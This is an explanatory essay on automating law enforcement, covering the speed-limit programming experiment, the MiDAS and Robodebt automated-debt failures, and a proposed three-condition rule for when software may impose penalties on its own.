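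The researchers told one group to follow the letter of the law and another to follow its intent, and gave a third a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Under the strictest programs, the driver could have received more than 500 tickets for a single trip, on a route that never had more than two police cars and often had none. The specification narrowed the differences between programs but did not remove them.

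All the programmers had exact figures for the car's speed and the limit, but they disagreed about how to count offences. If a sensor takes a reading every second and a car is over the limit for ten seconds, the driver could be charged with one offence or ten. They also disagreed about whether one mile an hour over should count. The car sometimes went over the limit on hills even with its cruise control set exactly at the limit, so a program with no tolerance would have punished a driver who was trying to obey. When the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive under the programs they had written, all but one said no, and she would agree only if she could write in a secret exemption for herself, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013).

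If a rule is bad, a machine that applies it evenly will make the same mistake with everybody. An officer may tolerate driving five or ten miles an hour over the limit, but software needs an exact number, and whoever picks it is in effect making law. Shay and her colleagues cautioned against leaving such choices to contractors. They suggested creating a body to set standards and letting the public examine the code. A legislature could also write the tolerance and the definition of a single offence into the statute.

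Adding a lawyer to the team may not be enough. In a later experiment, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (*Code-ifying the Law*, 2024) asked fifteen teams to turn part of the US bankruptcy code into a program that would tell users how the law applied to them. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired one with an advanced law student. With or without the law student, most of the tools gave incorrect legal advice and made the law look stricter than it was, and the participants did not notice. Bankruptcy law is much vaguer than a speed limit, and the participants were students, but their failure to notice the errors is a reason to test such software on cases with known answers before it is used to issue fines.

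### Does inefficiency protect people?

Hartzog and colleagues divide enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and argue that whenever a government automates one of these, it should deliberately keep some inefficiency and human judgment in another. For example, a person should examine what cameras flag and review any finding of guilt made by software. If the penalty is automatic too, people should at least run the appeals.

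A main argument against automatic penalties is that legislators wrote most laws expecting police to catch only a few offenders. Suppose the fine for speeding is $200 and police catch one speeding trip in a hundred. A driver then pays an average of $2 per speeding trip. A system that catches every such trip raises the average to $200 without any vote to make the law harsher. Human enforcement also leaves room for a driver who speeds to get a dying passenger to hospital, and for deliberate lawbreaking of the kind Thoreau and Martin Luther King defended.

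The point about penalties is right, but it supports lower fines at least as well as it supports less efficient enforcement. Inefficiency also spares people unequally, since some drivers escape a fine because they happened not to meet a patrol or because the officer liked them. Hartzog and colleagues acknowledge that police discretion has this problem. A published tolerance gives every driver the same leeway. Because no one can list every emergency in advance, drivers also need to be able to explain theirs to a person, though for a small fine they can do that after the ticket is issued.

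A less prominent part of their argument is stronger. An automatic accusation takes the government almost no effort, while the person accused has to find documents, wait on the telephone and perhaps miss work to answer it. Automation can shift effort from the government to the citizen without reducing the total. Two systems for policing public benefits did this on an enormous scale.

### MiDAS and Robodebt

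Both systems were civil and administrative, so police and arrests played little part. They are relevant because people faced automated accusations of wrongdoing and had money taken from them before anyone had properly investigated.

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The software compared claimants' reports with employers' reports, and in some cases it spread a worker's pay for a quarter evenly over all thirteen weeks. Someone who worked in January and February, lost the job and claimed benefits in March would then seem to have claimed while employed. The system sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person had stopped using. If no answer came within ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud. The agency demanded repayment plus a penalty of four times the amount, and it could take both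 from wages and tax refunds.

The state later reviewed these fraud findings. The software had made about 40,000 of them alone, and 85 per cent of those were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,600, of which 44 per cent were wrong. Human involvement seems to have helped, if the two groups of cases were similar, but a 44 per cent error rate is too high for it to count as a safeguard. The agency stopped making fully automatic findings in 2015. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that the people affected could sue the state for damages, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

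Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar error from 2016. The welfare agency divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and treated the result as their earnings in each fortnight. A student might work full time for thirteen fortnights and earn A$26,000, then have no income for the other thirteen and claim benefits. Her average would be A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would count A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight she claimed. She would then have to prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from several years before. Staff had previously checked about 20,000 such discrepancies a year, and the new system raised about that many a week.

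The government claimed about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from some 433,000 people. In November 2019 it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was not valid, and it later agreed to give refunds and to pay A$112 million in a class action. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. Escher and colleagues cite assessments that blame the design on a wish to be "tough on welfare" and save money. That wish may also explain why the system went into use with so little testing.

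The agency had inferred the offence from average earnings, though the sums looked like measurements because they came from official records. Cameras that time a car between two points also rely on an average, but a car that averages 60 miles an hour through a 50 zone must have broken the limit somewhere along the way. A student who averages A$1,000 a fortnight must have earned at least that much in some fortnight, but the agency can't tell from the average what she earned in the fortnights when she was claiming. A call to her employer could have shown the inference to be false.

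### Testing a graded rule

These examples suggest a compromise in which a machine may impose a penalty by itself only under three conditions. An instrument must have recorded the forbidden act itself, the penalty must be small and easy to undo, and the person penalized must be able to appeal easily to someone with the power to cancel it. Harry Surden, a law professor who discussed the speed-limit experiment at the 2013 conference, proposed a good standard for the third condition. Speaking about automatic copyright takedowns, he said that appealing should be as easy as the takedown itself.

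MiDAS and Robodebt would have failed all three conditions. The table shows how some other actions do.

| Action | Directly measured? | Small and reversible? | Easy appeal? | May a machine do it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 speeding fine | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the city provides one | Yes |
| A few hours' hold on one payment | No | Usually | Yes, by telephone | Only as a temporary measure |
| Frozen bank account | No | No | Often not | No |
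| Drone sent to a suspected gunshot | No | Mostly | There is no penalty to appeal | Yes, but only to look |
| Arrest | Seldom | No | Not in time | No |

A speeding fine easily meets the conditions if it stays small. A red-light ticket in California can cost nearly $500, which is a good reason for that state to require a person's approval. If an unpaid $50 fine rises to $150 and then leads to a suspended licence without anyone reviewing the case, the machine has imposed a serious penalty in stages. Each increase should therefore have to meet the conditions again, and no increase should take effect during an appeal.

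Small penalties fail to deter some drivers. In New York City, where camera tickets don't count towards suspending a licence, some cars have collected more than 100 speeding tickets in a year, and their owners owe an average of about $11,000 in unpaid fines. Another $50 fine will not stop them, so at that point an official should take over, find out who is driving and decide whether to seek a suspension.

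A machine should not be allowed to freeze a bank account by itself, because software infers fraud or money laundering from a pattern, and a person without money for rent or food can come to harm within days. In Britain, a bank that reports suspected laundering may have to wait seven working days for permission to release the money, and up to 31 more days if the authorities refuse. It may also be a crime for the bank to tell the customer why, and a customer who doesn't know the reason can't appeal effectively.

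Applied literally, though, the graded rule would also stop a bank's software from pausing one odd transfer, which seems too strict. A pensioner may never recover savings sent to a fraudster, whereas a genuine payment can usually go out a few hours late. The rule needs an exception for temporary holds that end automatically unless a person examines the case and extends them. If nobody at the bank reviews the alert, the customer gets the money back and the bank bears the cost of its delay.

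Sending a drone to a suspected gunshot also relies on an inference, often a poor one. Chicago's inspector general found in 2021 that police recorded evidence of a gun crime after only about 9 per cent of gunshot-detector alerts, though some of the others may have been real shots that left no trace. But sending a drone is closer to opening a file than to imposing a penalty. If its operator sees teenagers with fireworks, armed officers may never need to come, which is much safer for the teenagers. The city should limit what the drone films on the way and delete the footage if it shows nothing. Police should not stop people just for being near the source of the sound when the drone arrives.

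A machine should not order an arrest by itself, even when it measures the offence directly. Suppose a court has ordered a man to wear a GPS bracelet and stay away from his former partner, and the bracelet places him on her street. The signal may have drifted from the next road, where he works, and a night in a cell can't be refunded like a fine. Yet the woman could be killed while police wait for an analyst to check the alert. The alert should therefore send a patrol car to her house immediately, without human approval, and the officers can decide whether to make an arrest once they see if he is there.
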